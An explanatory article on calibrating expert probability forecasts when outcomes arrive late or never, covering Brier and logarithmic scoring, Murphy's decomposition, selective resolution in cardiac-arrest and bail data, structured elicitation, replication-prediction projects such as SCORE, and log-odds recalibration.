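# Calibrating expert probability judgements when outcomes arrive slowly or never

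## Calibration, scoring rules and outcomes that never arrive

An expert probability judgement is a specialist's numerical estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. Weather forecasters give such estimates for rain, doctors for a patient's recovery, engineers for the failure of a machine, and scientists for the chance that a colleague's finding will hold up in a new experiment. The usual way to find out how far to trust these estimates is to collect many of them and compare them with what happened. This works well for rain, but badly when the outcome takes decades to arrive, arrives for only some of the claims, or never arrives. In those cases, anyone checking the experts needs a substitute for the outcome.

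### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which she gives 80% turn out true, and likewise for every other probability she states. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single claim cannot show whether she is calibrated. If she gives a claim 80% and it proves false, she may still be perfectly calibrated, since about one in five of her 80% claims should be false.

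Calibration is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days can be calibrated in the long run by saying 30% every morning, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists call calibrated forecasts "reliable", and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if one ignores how much information they contain.

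The 30% forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. A forecaster can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Someone who gives 60% to every true claim and 50% to every false one has separated the two kinds completely, but the claims she gave 60% came true 100% of the time, and the claims she gave 50% never did.

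### Scores that reward honest numbers

The best-known score for probabilities comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters who put down whatever would score best because they found the scoring system easier to analyse than the weather. In its usual modern form, the score he proposed is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Brier's original version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and must be halved to compare them with most modern ones.

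The reason this score resists gaming takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r. With probability p she will score (1 − r)², and otherwise r², so the score she expects is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when r equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

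If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a dishonest 100%, so the score would push everyone towards 0 and 1, as Kolassa warns in *The Brier score and its decomposition*. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects her best score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. This is the definition in Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), which treats scores as rewards, so that higher is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) observes that most of the more recent literature treats scores as penalties, so that lower is better.

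The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(r) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − r) if it is false. Always saying 50% scores 0.693. The two rules differ sharply near certainty. An expert who gives 99% to a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gives 99.9% gets 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and an expert who said 100% would get an infinite score. This difference matters when the subject is rare disasters. An engineer who believes a risk is one in a thousand but reports one in a hundred adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier score, about 0.03% of the score for always saying 50%. The same tenfold exaggeration adds about 0.007 to her expected logarithmic score, which is still small but is about 1% of the score for always saying 50%.

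A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only on the claims a forecaster answers. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that a forecaster who can choose her claims can improve her average score by avoiding uncertain ones. The best expected Brier score on a claim with a true probability of q is q(1 − q), which is largest at 50%. So a forecaster who wants to lower an average of 0.16 should skip every claim with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if she knows that probability exactly. The uncertain claims she skips are often the ones people need help with.

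### Splitting the Brier score

A single number does not show why a forecaster did badly. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty.

To calculate them, sort the claims into groups that received the same probability.

- **Miscalibration** is the squared difference between a group's stated probability and the share of the group that proved true, averaged over the groups with larger groups counting for more.
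- **Discrimination** is the squared difference between that share and the overall base rate (the share of all the claims that proved true), averaged in the same way. Murphy called this term "resolution", which has nothing to do with a claim resolving, that is, with its outcome becoming known.
- **Base-rate uncertainty** is the base rate times one minus the base rate. The forecaster has no influence on it.

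An expert gives 80% to ten claims, of which six are true, and 40% to ten more, of which three are true. Her miscalibration is the average of (0.8 − 0.6)² and (0.4 − 0.3)², or 0.025. Nine of the twenty claims are true, a base rate of 45%. The rates in the two groups, 60% and 30%, are each 15 points from the base rate, so her discrimination is 0.15², or 0.0225. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. Her Brier score is therefore 0.025 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.25, the same as if she had given every claim 50%.

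She does know something, though, as a comparison with other possible forecasts for the same claims makes plain:

| Forecasts | First ten claims (six true) | Second ten claims (three true) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own | 80% | 40% | 0.25 |
| Corrected to the observed shares | 60% | 30% | 0.225 |
| The base rate every time | 45% | 45% | 0.2475 |
| Always even odds | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

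Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that Murphy's terms are differences between such rows. Miscalibration is what the expert would gain from the correction (0.25 − 0.225 = 0.025). Discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the base rate (0.2475 − 0.225 = 0.0225). Her overconfidence worsened her score by slightly more than her knowledge improved it, so she scored slightly worse than the base rate.

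Statistical correction can repair miscalibration but cannot improve discrimination, according to Zhu and Ebert's account of forecast verification. An organiser with enough of an expert's resolved forecasts can estimate a correction from them and apply it to her new probabilities. This recalibration can make an overconfident but knowledgeable expert's forecasts useful, but it doesn't help if the expert cannot tell true claims from false.

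The corrected row in the table uses hindsight and rests on only ten claims. A perfectly calibrated expert who gives 80% to ten independent claims will see six or fewer come true about 12% of the time, so the example is weak evidence that its expert is overconfident. If experts use so many different probabilities that almost every claim has its own, each group contains only one or two claims, and the observed shares are mostly noise. Analysts then usually round the forecasts into broader bins, but Merkle and Hartman (2018) say in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the estimates of Murphy's terms are still biased.

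They also raise a difficulty that matters more for mixed sets of claims. A base rate is meaningful for daily rain, but for a list that runs from elections to disease counts, it depends on which answer the organisers happened to label "yes". In the example of twenty claims, if we replace each of the second ten with its opposite, the expert gives those ten 60% and seven are true. Her knowledge, her score of 0.25 and her miscalibration of 0.025 are unchanged. But the base rate is now 65%, the share of true claims in each group is only five points from it, and her measured discrimination falls from 0.0225 to 0.0025. Claims about whether a finding will replicate at least share a natural "yes", which a miscellaneous list of technical claims may not.

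Gneiting and Raftery point out that forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when they forecast exactly the same cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others. For example, a Brier score of 0.15 may be excellent in a field where half of the claims are true but poor in a field where nearly all of them are.

### Prompt, late, partial and missing outcomes

This arithmetic requires known outcomes. How soon outcomes arrive, and for which claims, affects what an expert can learn from her mistakes and what others can conclude from her score.

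**Prompt outcomes** are the easy case. A weather forecaster who says 70% today sees tomorrow whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, write that experience builds expertise only where it brings immediate and accurate feedback, and *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) adds that the environment must be predictable enough to learn from. Weather forecasting meets both conditions, and its record suggests improvement. In a series of 85 early forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only about half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given 80% or more. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Feedback is the obvious explanation for the difference,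 though these two results cannot prove it.

**Delayed outcomes** do not change the mathematics of scoring. If someone will apply a proper rule in 2050, an expert still gets the best expected score by answering honestly today. But she may not care much about a score that distant, and she will have made all her other forecasts before the first result gives her any feedback. She may also have retired by then. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, counts very long-range forecasts among the questions that are unverifiable in practice, since the people who asked may not live to see the answer.

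An organiser can give experts a reason to be honest even if some claims never resolve. In Lehmann's example, experts judge whether ten studies would replicate. Honest reporting remains their best strategy as long as there is some chance that a new experiment will test at least one of the studies and a proper scoring rule will then apply. A fixed chance of being scored multiplies the expected score by a constant, so it doesn't change which report is best. If the organiser picks the studies to test at random, the scores on those studies are also a fair sample of the scores the others would have received.

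Without the lottery, the result is **selective resolution**, in which the claims that resolve differ systematically from those that do not. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where courts want to predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss his trial or commit another crime. When a judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out. The recorded outcomes therefore come from people whom judges thought safe to release, and a score calculated from them is weak evidence about predictions for the people judges thought dangerous.

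Many patients whose hearts have stopped and been restarted remain in a coma, and doctors who expect no recovery often withdraw life support, after which the patient dies. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, followed 2,391 such patients at one American centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had an observed poor outcome. For the other 1,431, or 60%, the outcome under full treatment was uncertain, because they died after life support was withdrawn, or from organ failure or a second arrest that less-than-full treatment might have influenced. The estimated share of patients able to recover is 26% if this whole group is counted as hopeless and 86% if it is all counted as recoverable. Leaving the group out gives 65%, which is no better justified, since doctors did not choose at random whose life support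 to withdraw. A physician whose probabilities look perfectly calibrated against one of these base rates will look badly wrong against another.

Selection of this kind also misleads experts. A doctor who thinks a patient has no chance of recovery recommends withdrawing life-sustaining treatment, the patient dies, and the death appears to confirm the judgement. Elmer and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The doctor gets plenty of prompt feedback, all of it consistent with the original judgement. This is arguably worse than getting no feedback, which would at least give the doctor no grounds for growing more confident.

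The same problem affects computer models. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared prediction models on patients of this kind in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*. Models that discriminated about equally well among patients with known outcomes could still give quite different probabilities for patients whose outcomes were unknown. Shen and colleagues therefore report two separate results for each model: accuracy where the outcome is known and agreement with expert opinion where it is not. Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by reweighting the resolved cases, but only if they know what caused the selection, and at the bedside the cause may have been something nobody recorded.

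**Claims that never resolve** include any claim about whether a particular patient in the uncertain group would have woken had treatment continued. This is a counterfactual question, about events that did not happen, so waiting will not answer it. Policy advice raises many such questions, because a minister who follows one expert's recommendation never sees the consequences of the alternative.

Some outcomes never arrive because precautions prevent them. If an inspector gives a dam a 30% chance of failing and the owner reinforces it, the dam's survival tells us almost nothing about whether 30% was right. The forecast itself may also change the outcome. Sempere and Lawsen mention predictions about Ebola, where different forecasts may provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. A prediction of many deaths that brings in doctors can end up looking like a false alarm.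 With other risks, the outcome would be visible, but nobody would be able to reward the expert for predicting it. Lehmann gives the example of a firm that asks an adviser for the probability that it will go bankrupt and pays her at the end of the quarter. She is paid only if the firm survives, so her best answer is zero whatever she believes. An expert asked about a global catastrophe has a similar incentive.

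Claims in this last group have no Brier score, and no direct observation can show that an expert's probabilities for them are miscalibrated. Those probabilities may still be good or bad, but evidence of their quality has to be indirect.

### Elicitation, the Delphi method and safety cases

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. In the cardiac-arrest study, for example, Elmer and colleagues recruited 38 specialists who met at least two of three criteria (long clinical experience, recent publications, a leading role in a large trial). Groups of three or four met by video, saw the same anonymised case with its brain scans, and could question a presenter who had access to the medical record. Each expert then independently estimated how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if life support had continued,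 choosing one of seven bands from "no chance" to "more likely than not". In 518 of the 1,431 cases, every expert in the group put the chance below 1%. In 686, nearly half, the experts disagreed about whether it was below 1%. The researchers also slipped in 30 patients who had in fact recovered, and the experts' median answer for them was the top band, with no estimate below the 25–50% band. This result is reassuring about discrimination, but it cannot show whether patients in the 1% band would have woken 1% of the time, and Elmer and colleagues say they cannot reliably assess calibration for most of their cases.

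The Delphi method elicits judgements in rounds. Experts answer separately, receive an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise. Separate first answers keep the panel from simply following whoever speaks first, and anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds or keep disagreeing with an eminent colleague. The specialists in the cardiac-arrest study, by contrast, heard the case together but gave one answer each and had no second round. A Delphi panel's answers usually end closer together than they began, which helps anyone who needs a single number, but without outcomes this agreement cannot show whether the number is also closer to the truth.

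A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI. The argument is a tree of claims. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the top claim of an example is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One claim beneath it is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Further down is a claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. The leaf claims at the bottom rest directly on evidence. For example, a successful test of the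 shutdown protocol supports a leaf claim about the emergency shutdown.

The example is hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues themselves note that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure. An expert can take that doubt into account when putting a probability on the leaf claim, and Barrett and colleagues look for ways to obtain such probabilities, including a Delphi panel that uses language models instead of experts. Scoring the probabilities is harder, because the seven-day claim gets a real test only if someone mounts a new kind of attack with the system's help. If the developer doubts the claim enough to withhold the system, the test will never happen.

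## Replication forecasts scored against new experiments

Published findings in psychology, economics and the other social sciences are much easier to test than a claim about an emergency shutdown. Another team can repeat the study on new participants, or look for the same pattern in records that the original researchers did not use. If other researchers have already estimated how likely the finding is to hold up, their forecasts can be scored against the new result. Several projects have collected such forecasts since 2012, and they are the best-studied case of experts assigning probabilities to research claims that were later tested.

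### What counts as a successful replication

In nearly all of this work, a replication succeeds if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original and the effect is statistically significant. By convention, a result is significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no effect. Success counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so the usual scores apply to these forecasts.

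That 1 or 0 is a noisy measure of whether the original claim is true. A replication can miss a real effect because its sample is too small. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose an expert gives a claim a probability π of being true, and the replication has power w. If the claim is false, the replication still has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the right direction. The probability of success is then

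πw + (1 − π) × 0.025.

An expert who is 80% sure that a claim is true should forecast a 72.5% chance of successful replication if the new experiment has 90% power, but only 48.5% if it has 60% power. If she answers 80% both times, she will look overconfident, even if she is perfectly calibrated about which claims are true.

Power depends on the real size of the effect, which nobody knows beforehand. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. The median power to detect an effect as large as the original was 99.6%. But the median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A study with a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 has only about a 44% chance of detecting one of 0.10, so some of the failed replications may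 have missed small but real effects.

By the usual criterion, 49% of the 164 papers replicated. About 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern from the original. Tyner and colleagues also tried twelve other definitions of success, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new data, so the original result contributes to the test of whether it replicated. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to lie within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that finds a real effect of a different size can count as a failure. Part of the spread reflects different samples, because not every definition suits every paper. Still, an expert whose forecasts average 50% would look about right by the usual criterion, much too optimistic by the strictest and much too pessimistic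 by the most generous.

The usual criterion is also harder to meet than many people assume. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* finds that a significant result does not by itself make a successful replication likely, but does make it likely that the original study got the direction of the effect right. A forecaster who is thinking about direction will therefore overestimate the chance of replication. A finding can also replicate and still be wrong, because both studies may use the same faulty measure. Scores in this field show how well people predict the result of a particular kind of experiment, and that result is related to whether the claim is true but does not establish it.

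### The four stages of a repliCATS group

Tyner and colleagues' replications were part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find quicker ways of judging research. The programme began in 2019 and drew claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Two independent teams collected human forecasts of which claims would replicate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

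One team, repliCATS, is based at the University of Melbourne and worked with small groups. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) present its procedure in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. It resembles the Delphi method and has four stages, whose initials spell IDEA:

1. *Investigate.* Each participant reads the claim, its main statistics and the paper. She then privately gives the lowest and highest probabilities of replication she finds plausible, followed by her best estimate, and writes down her reasons.
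2. *Discuss.* The online platform shows everyone's numbers and reasons under avatars that hide their names. The group members comment and argue.
3. *Estimate.* Each participant privately gives a second set of numbers, which may be the same as the first.
4. *Aggregate.* The organisers combine the second-round numbers into one probability with a formula.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes one round of forecasts, made in groups of four to six. Participants gave low and high figures before their best estimate, which encouraged them to think of reasons on both sides. The organisers also told them to imagine a replication with 90% power to detect an effect between half and three-quarters of the original size. This instruction matters because people with identical beliefs about a claim should give different forecasts if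 they assume different power, as the formula above shows.

Participants don't have to agree by the end, so the final forecast depends on the formula used to combine their judgements in the last stage. The simplest choice is an average. *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the project's data on 4,000 claims and a 25-claim pilot, reports 38 aggregation methods, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that some of them rely on information specific to this procedure.

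*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, an early repliCATS study, reported that letting participants learn from one another through discussion made their forecasts more accurate overall, with results comparable to the best that prediction markets had achieved.

### The surveys and markets of Replication Markets

The other team, Replication Markets, asked people to forecast alone in a survey and then to bet. Survey participants gave probabilities for claims in batches of ten. In the round on COVID-19 research, the organisers ranked the participants in each batch and paid the top four $80, $40, $20 and $20. They could pay before any replication took place because they estimated each person's accuracy from the other participants' answers, a method known as surrogate scoring. Paying only the top ranks is not a proper scoring rule, because a participant who expects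 her honest probabilities to put her in fifth place may do better by reporting more extreme ones.

In the market, participants traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks a finding has a 75% chance of replicating should buy a contract priced at 0.60 tokens, since she expects to gain 0.15 tokens. Her purchase pushes the price up, and the organisers read the final price as the traders' collective probability that the finding will replicate.

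In the replication markets before SCORE, as Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) describe in *Predicting replicability*, an automated market maker set the prices using a logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from r₀ to r gains

b ln(r/r₀) if the finding replicates,
b ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀)) if it does not,

where b is a constant that the organisers choose, and a negative gain is a loss. She receives the improvement in the logarithmic score between the old price and the new one. The rule is therefore proper for a single trade: if she wants to maximise her expected winnings and has enough tokens, she should move the price to the probability she believes. A trader who moves a price from 80% to 60% wins 0.69b if the finding fails and loses 0.29b if it replicates. If she really believes 60%, she expects to gain about 0.10b.

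SCORE's researchers could test only a small fraction of the claims, so Replication Markets cancelled the contracts on untested claims and multiplied the payouts on the tested ones. If one claim in fifty is tested, a payout fifty times as large keeps the contract's expected value the same. This is the lottery from Lehmann's example on a larger scale, except that the tested claims were not a random sample.

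The team set the opening prices in the COVID-19 markets from the original studies' p-values. A result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. Claims with a p-value of 0.001 or less opened at 0.80, those between 0.001 and 0.01 at 0.40, and the rest at 0.30. Past replications justified such a wide gap. In the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled from earlier projects, 74% of findings with a p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the others.

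### Three thousand papers and 37 outcomes

Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), describes how forecasts for 3,000 claims were collected but reports no scores, because COVID-19 restrictions had delayed the replications.

Both teams had forecast the replicability of the same 3,000 papers. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, Mody and colleagues (2026) checked the forecasts against 37 independent, high-powered replications, which covered about 1% of the papers.

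Their main measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that failed, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. For example, suppose two claims that replicated had forecasts of 80% and 60%, and two that failed had 70% and 40%. The successful claim has the higher forecast in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. If we divide all four forecasts by ten, the AUC is still 0.75, but the forecasts are now far too low, since half the claims replicated. A good AUC is therefore not evidence of calibration.

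Mody and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.76 for both teams. Median classification accuracy, the share of claims for which the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. The difference amounts to about two of the 37 claims, so it is no reason to prefer markets to groups.

The Center for Open Science's announcement gives higher success rates of 76% and 78%, but these are for each team's best-performing metric. The full ranges were 68–76% for Replication Markets and 59–78% for repliCATS. With so few outcomes, the best of many metrics probably leads partly by luck. The repliCATS team had 38 ways of combining its answers, which is more than the number of replications Mody and colleagues had for judging them.

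The ranges show the spread between metrics, so they leave out the uncertainty from having only 37 outcomes. If about half of those claims replicated, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.92 around an AUC of 0.76. The forecasters very probably did better than chance, but the data are too few to show whether their skill was modest or excellent. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in Machine Assessment of Replicability*, could not report better-than-chance performance for the programme's automated systems.

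The New York Times (2026) gave a larger count of 132 replications and reported that experts were right on about three-quarters of them. Even by that count, more than 95% of the 3,000 papers have no outcome.

### Right on average, weak on individual claims

In the COVID-19 round, both teams judged the same 100 claims, so their forecasts can be compared. The claims came from preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review) about human behaviour in the pandemic, such as the effect of political affiliation on social distancing. Researchers completed replications of 35 claims, and 29 of those replications had enough statistical power to count. Of the 29, 19 succeeded (about 66%).

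Two groups took part in a test of the repliCATS method. The 98 experienced participants were mostly graduate students and researchers who had assessed research claims for the project before. The 88 beginners were undergraduates who took part for course credit. After discussion, the experienced participants' forecasts averaged 65% and the beginners' averaged 69%, both close to the actual replication rate.

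There is little evidence that they knew which claims would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.25 for the experienced participants and 0.18 for the beginners, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the best straight-line correction, chosen with hindsight, would have given a Brier score only 6% better than always stating the base rate for the experienced participants, and 3% better for the beginners. These percentages are the squares of the correlations.

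*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* concludes that both experienced participants and beginners had some ability to do better than chance. Individual experienced participants put 61% of claims on the correct side of 50%, and beginners 69%. But chance is an easy standard here, because 66% of the claims replicated and someone who always predicted success would have been right that often.

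The study's other measure of accuracy is one minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which gives 0.57 for the experienced participants and 0.58 for the beginners. Any score based on absolute differences rewards exaggeration, and someone who forecast 100% for every claim would have scored 0.66.

Experience made little difference to accuracy. The experienced participants scored almost twice as high as the beginners on a quiz about statistics and research methods, but a statistical test ruled out a gap of more than five points between the two groups' accuracy on the second measure. Neither quiz scores nor previous work on evaluating research predicted who would classify more claims correctly. The beginners changed their estimates more after discussion and tended to move them in the right direction.

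The experienced groups' forecasts also correlated more strongly with the market prices across all 100 claims (0.68) than the beginners' did (0.35), but they were not measurably more accurate.

These results don't show that expertise is useless. The experienced participants knew about research methods, but few of them can have been specialists in pandemic humour or in COVID-19 among older Mexican adults, two of the topics they faced. Also, 13 of the 29 replications used existing data, although the question was about a direct repetition of the study.

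Still, people with little training have done fairly well elsewhere. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Participants were right 59% of the time when they read only a description of the study, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

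Strength of evidence mattered in the COVID-19 markets too. The final prices were on the correct side of 50% for 69% of the 29 claims, compared with 76% for the opening prices, which were based only on the p-value. The difference is only two claims, but there is no sign that trading improved on the p-value rule.

### Optimism in other replication markets

Forecasters have usually expected too many findings to replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts about classic experiments in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the experiments, and early-career researchers later took the lead on many of them. The average market price implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, and a survey of the same traders implied 65%. Of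 the 28 findings, 16 (57%) replicated.

The markets had a Brier score of 0.22 and the survey 0.24. Forecasting 57% for every finding, the share that actually replicated, would have scored 0.245. The survey barely beat that baseline and the markets beat it somewhat, although no forecaster could have known the base rate in advance. The markets overestimated the replication rate by 13 points, which accounts for about 0.017 of their score.

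Gordon and colleagues found the same optimism when they combined four earlier projects with a total of 103 findings. The average market price implied a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of the findings replicated, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The markets still put 73% of the findings on the correct side of 50%, compared with 66% for surveys of the same people. SCORE began after these encouraging results.

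The table compares those four projects with the two later ones. Its last column shows how often someone would have been right by always predicting the more common result. Knowing which result was more common takes hindsight, but this baseline is harder to beat than a coin toss.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Average final price | Market correct | More common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
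| Psychology journals | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 63% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 54% |
| Experiments in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 62% |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 66% | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Classic findings | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 57% |

Prediction markets distinguished very well between the experiments from *Science* and *Nature* that replicated and those that did not, and their average price almost exactly matched the share that replicated. In experimental economics, the markets did no better than someone who predicted that every study would replicate.

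Some of the forecasters' apparent optimism may be due to low power in the replications. The projects on psychology journals and experimental economics had about 90% power to detect the original effect, which is too little if real effects are much smaller than published ones. Average prices for these two projects were 18 and 14 points too high. The researchers who repeated the *Science* and *Nature* experiments collected more data whenever the first attempt failed, until they had 90% power to detect half the original effect, and the gap was about one point. But Many Labs 2 used very large samples and the gap was 19 points. Its criterion for success was also much stricter, a p-value below 0.0001, so its result doesn't show how much of the pattern low power explains.

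Forecasts have done worst outside ordinary replications of social science. In a study summarised by the COVID-19 preprint study, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked cancer researchers, who averaged about 90 papers each, to predict the results of replicating five mouse experiments. None of the five replicated, and the researchers correctly predicted the statistical result in only 30% of cases. This shows that they expected too much of these experiments, but their discrimination can't be measured without a successful replication to compare with the failures.

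Viganola and colleagues collected forecasts for 22 tests of whether established social theories would hold in a new context. Surveys and markets were both right half of the time. Many of the same methods had worked on direct replications, where forecasters can look up the original result and judge whether it was a fluke. In a new setting, they must also judge whether the theory extends that far. Skill at predicting whether a study will replicate may therefore be weak evidence of skill at predicting whether its conclusion applies elsewhere.

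### How much calibration a few dozen outcomes can show

A close match between the average forecast and the overall replication rate is a weak form of calibration. Someone who gives 90% to the claims that fail and 40% to those that succeed can achieve it if the proportions are right. It can also easily happen by luck when there are few outcomes. In the COVID-19 study, 29 outcomes leave a margin of about 17 percentage points either side of the 66% replication rate, so average forecasts from about 50% to 80% would have been compatible with the results. The 13-point overestimate for the classic findings could also be due to chance, because Chandrashekar and colleagues calculate that with 28 findings they could reliably have detected only errors of about 25 points or more.

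A proper calibration check compares forecasts with outcomes at each level of confidence. If 37 claims are spread evenly over five levels, each level contains only about seven, but measuring the success rate of a forecaster's 80% claims to within ten points would take about 60 outcomes at that level alone.

Across the six sets in the table, 85 of 160 findings replicated, or 53%, against an average market price of 64%. This is fairly strong evidence that markets have been too optimistic overall. But the error in individual sets ranged from 19 points too high to four points too low, so the combined figure is a poor guide to the next set.

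There is much less evidence about any individual expert. Each experienced participant in the COVID-19 study assessed ten of the 100 claims, and only 29 of the 100 produced usable outcomes, so a typical participant had about three, too few to judge a person's calibration. These projects test groups and markets, and an organiser can learn almost nothing from them about whether to trust a particular specialist's 90%.

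Discrimination is easier to establish than calibration with a small sample, because every finding that replicated can be compared with every finding that failed. So 37 outcomes can support the conclusion that SCORE's forecasters distinguished the two better than chance, but they can't settle whether findings given an 80% chance of replicating would do so about 80% of the time.

### Whether the replicated papers represent the rest

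SCORE's organisers randomly sampled 1,500 papers for possible replication, so that the mix of journals and years would match the original 3,900. Selection after that was not random, because a study went ahead only if a team with the right expertise, time and money took it on. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164.

This raised psychology's share from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed replications and lowered political science's from 14% to 9%. The shift between disciplines probably had little effect on the overall replication rate, because restoring their original weights moves it only from 49% to 50%.

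Feasibility is more worrying, because a ten-minute online survey experiment is much cheaper to repeat than a study that follows families for a decade. Tyner and colleagues say that expensive research could plausibly be more replicable, less replicable or about the same. The forecasters' accuracy may also vary, since they have probably seen many more replications of short experiments than of long studies. The 37 scored papers cannot settle either question for research that teams could not afford to repeat.

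The other projects made their own selections. For the COVID-19 round, organisers looked for claims that someone could replicate by November 2020. The coordinator of the Hong Kong replications picked influential experiments, with a median of about 1,000 citations. Famous findings may be easier to forecast because researchers have had years to hear doubts about them.

All of these projects also left out claims without a statistical test. SCORE tested only positive results from quantitative studies, so its forecasters could look at a sample size and a p-value before giving a probability. The COVID-19 opening prices show how well a forecaster can do with the p-value alone, and the laypeople in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study did better when they had similar information. An expert judging a claim without such statistics lacks one of the best clues these forecasters had.

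## Using past outcomes to correct new forecasts

An organiser who knows that replication markets have been too optimistic could lower the next market's prices before acting on them. The organiser could also adjust a single expert's forecasts once enough of her earlier ones have resolved. This recalibration needs outcomes only for the old claims, so it suits new claims that may never resolve. It works only if experts are wrong about the new claims in the same way as they were about the old ones.

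### A straight line in log-odds

The usual correction converts probabilities to log-odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39, 95% has 2.94, and 20% has −1.39. The correction is a straight line on this scale:

log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(stated).

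The organiser chooses the a and b that would have given the resolved forecasts the best total logarithmic score after correction. She then applies the same formula to each new forecast and converts the result back to a probability. This probability always lies between 0 and 100%, whereas subtracting ten points from every forecast could make some of them negative.

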